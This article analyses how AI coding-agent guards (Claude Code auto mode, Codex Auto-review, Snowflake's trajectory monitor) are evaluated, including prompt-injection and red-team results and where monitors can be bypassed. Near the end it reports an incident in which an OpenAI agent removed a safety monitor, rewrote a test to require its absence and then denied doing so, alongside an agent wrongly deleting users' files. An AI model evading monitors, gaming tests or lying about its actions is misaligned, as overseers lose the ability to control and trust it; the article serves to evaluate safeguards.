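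These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose serious harm occurred in five of every 1,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 80 of 1,000 manual sessions and 200 of 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Users also choose their mode and may use manual approval for riskier work. The result fits Anthropic's conclusion but can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

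### Outside attacks on the guard

For the third test, Anthropic worked with the AI safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding tasks. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the guard, mainly by giving it more facts about the agent's environment. Apollo then tested the improved guard on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

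The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks combined. The improvement on unseen attacks is the better evidence, because Anthropic could have tuned the guard to the shared ones. Anthropic does not report how the changes affected false alarms, so part of the gain could come from a stricter guard. It warns that 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary work, since Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

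The evaluation company Trajectory Labs ran the fourth test, which covered prompt injection. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have led to serious harm such as fraud or stolen data. The test also included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a similar guard called Auto-review.

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded without the guard | With the guard |
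|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result provides very little evidence about auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the guard had almost nothing to stop. The ten runs of each scenario are also not independent. If each scenario counts as one test, zero successes in 72 tests is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

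The same test is more informative about OpenAI's guard. With that guard on, about 69% fewer attacks succeeded. The test can't show which company's guard is better, because the underlying models performed so differently without one. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the protections in the companies' own browser tools. The test didn't include the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released the week before Anthropic published these results.

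### When people still review by hand

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, it announced in October that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans.

Some customers in Vorwerck's accounts follow similar advice. An engineer at Gusto checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, including deleting a folder and everything in it, and leave other decisions to the guard. This is close to Hong and colleagues' recommendation to use fixed rules where possible and a model for the rest. A manager at Garner Health configured the guard never to approve messages to other people.

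### Auto-review: a sandbox before the guard

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks its access to the network. It has to ask the user before doing anything outside these limits. With Auto-review on, it asks a second model instead.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results at OpenAI. In an example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

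Both companies therefore put a cheap filter before the expensive check. In Claude Code, the final filter is a model's one-word verdict. In Codex it is the sandbox, and the reviewer, GPT-5.4 set to a low level of reasoning at launch, reasons about every request that reaches it. The average cost per action in OpenAI's example is

cost = 0.072 × reasoning check

The sandbox applies its limits reliably but can't judge what the user wants. Many of the requests it sends for review are ordinary, such as running a simple script or contacting a website. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox if too many such requests need review, instead of relying on the guard to keep approving them.

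The two guards also receive different information.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages to the user | no | yes |
| Tool results | no, apart from selected facts | yes, relevant ones |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | no | no |
| Own checks of the environment | none described | yes, read-only, but rarely |
| Hands over or stops after | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews in the same turn |

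Auto-review can use a tool result to check whether the agent looked up a job's number before cancelling it. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written and the agent's arguments for its own actions. In OpenAI's tests, attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not say how, so we can't tell from these cases whether hiding tool results from the reviewer would have helped.

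When Auto-review denies an action, the user can approve it for one more attempt. The reviewer checks the action again, with the user's approval as evidence, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. Like Claude Code's guard, it works from a written policy, which companies and individual users can change.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues compared a sample of requests from OpenAI's staff with requests that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the sample. If all the requests in the sample were harmless, its false positive rate would be 0.9%. But users approve almost everything, so some of the denials may have been correct.

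The figures for recall come from artificial cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections, three types of attack | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections, all types | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard cases | 96.1% |

The 99.3% figure covers attacks that run external code, steal passwords or upload data. Including attacks that delete or alter data lowers it to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not very serious. On MonitoringBench, a trajectory counts as caught if Auto-review would deny any of its actions. The guard therefore has several chances to catch each trajectory, and gets credit even if it denies a harmless step and allows the harmful one.

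The 90.3% for overeager actions and the 83% that Claude Code's guard caught don't show which guard is better, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used 52 real ones. Anthropic's guard did much better on simulated data theft than on those real actions.

### Actions the reviewer never sees

Auto-review can only stop actions that reach it. In July 2026, after reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, Thibault Sottiaux explained the cause in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). The agent had tried to make the setting that normally points to the user's home folder point to a temporary one, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The statement doesn't include the number of sessions run in each mode,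 so readers can't tell from it how much the protections reduced the risk.

Actions inside the sandbox can also be harmful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI in which agents weakened safety monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work. In one, an agent removed a monitor from a system it was copying and replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

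OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. In October, OpenAI added specific instructions about attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security doesn't report whether Auto-review had checked the actions in these incidents. If the agent only edited files it was allowed to change, Auto-review would not have checked the edits. Better instructions would not help in that case until the agent tried to cross the sandbox's boundary. Claude Code has a similar gap because its guard does not check edits inside the project folder.

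Trębacz and colleagues warned in April that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes several layers of protection meant to limit the harm if one layer fails. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. It says a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that sandboxing alone was not enough.

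### Snowflake: reviewing whole trajectories

The data company Snowflake built a guard that reviews an agent's whole trajectory and alerts security staff, though its announcement doesn't describe the guard blocking individual actions. A small model screens each trajectory, and a reasoning model examines those it flags. The reasoning model also receives information about the user's role and the work the company has authorised.

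That information made a large difference in a trial on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to attack the company's systems. The guard found potentially risky activity by every one of these staff, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account.

In a second trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff, it flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing normal development work that looked like network mapping.

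Snowflake now runs the guard on about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. People may be able to investigate that many, but a low flag rate is only useful if the guard catches most of the dangerous cases. In the trial, three reasoning models reviewed every trajectory, including those the guard had passed, and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. Snowflake could have estimated recall from that review, but it hasn't published an estimate.
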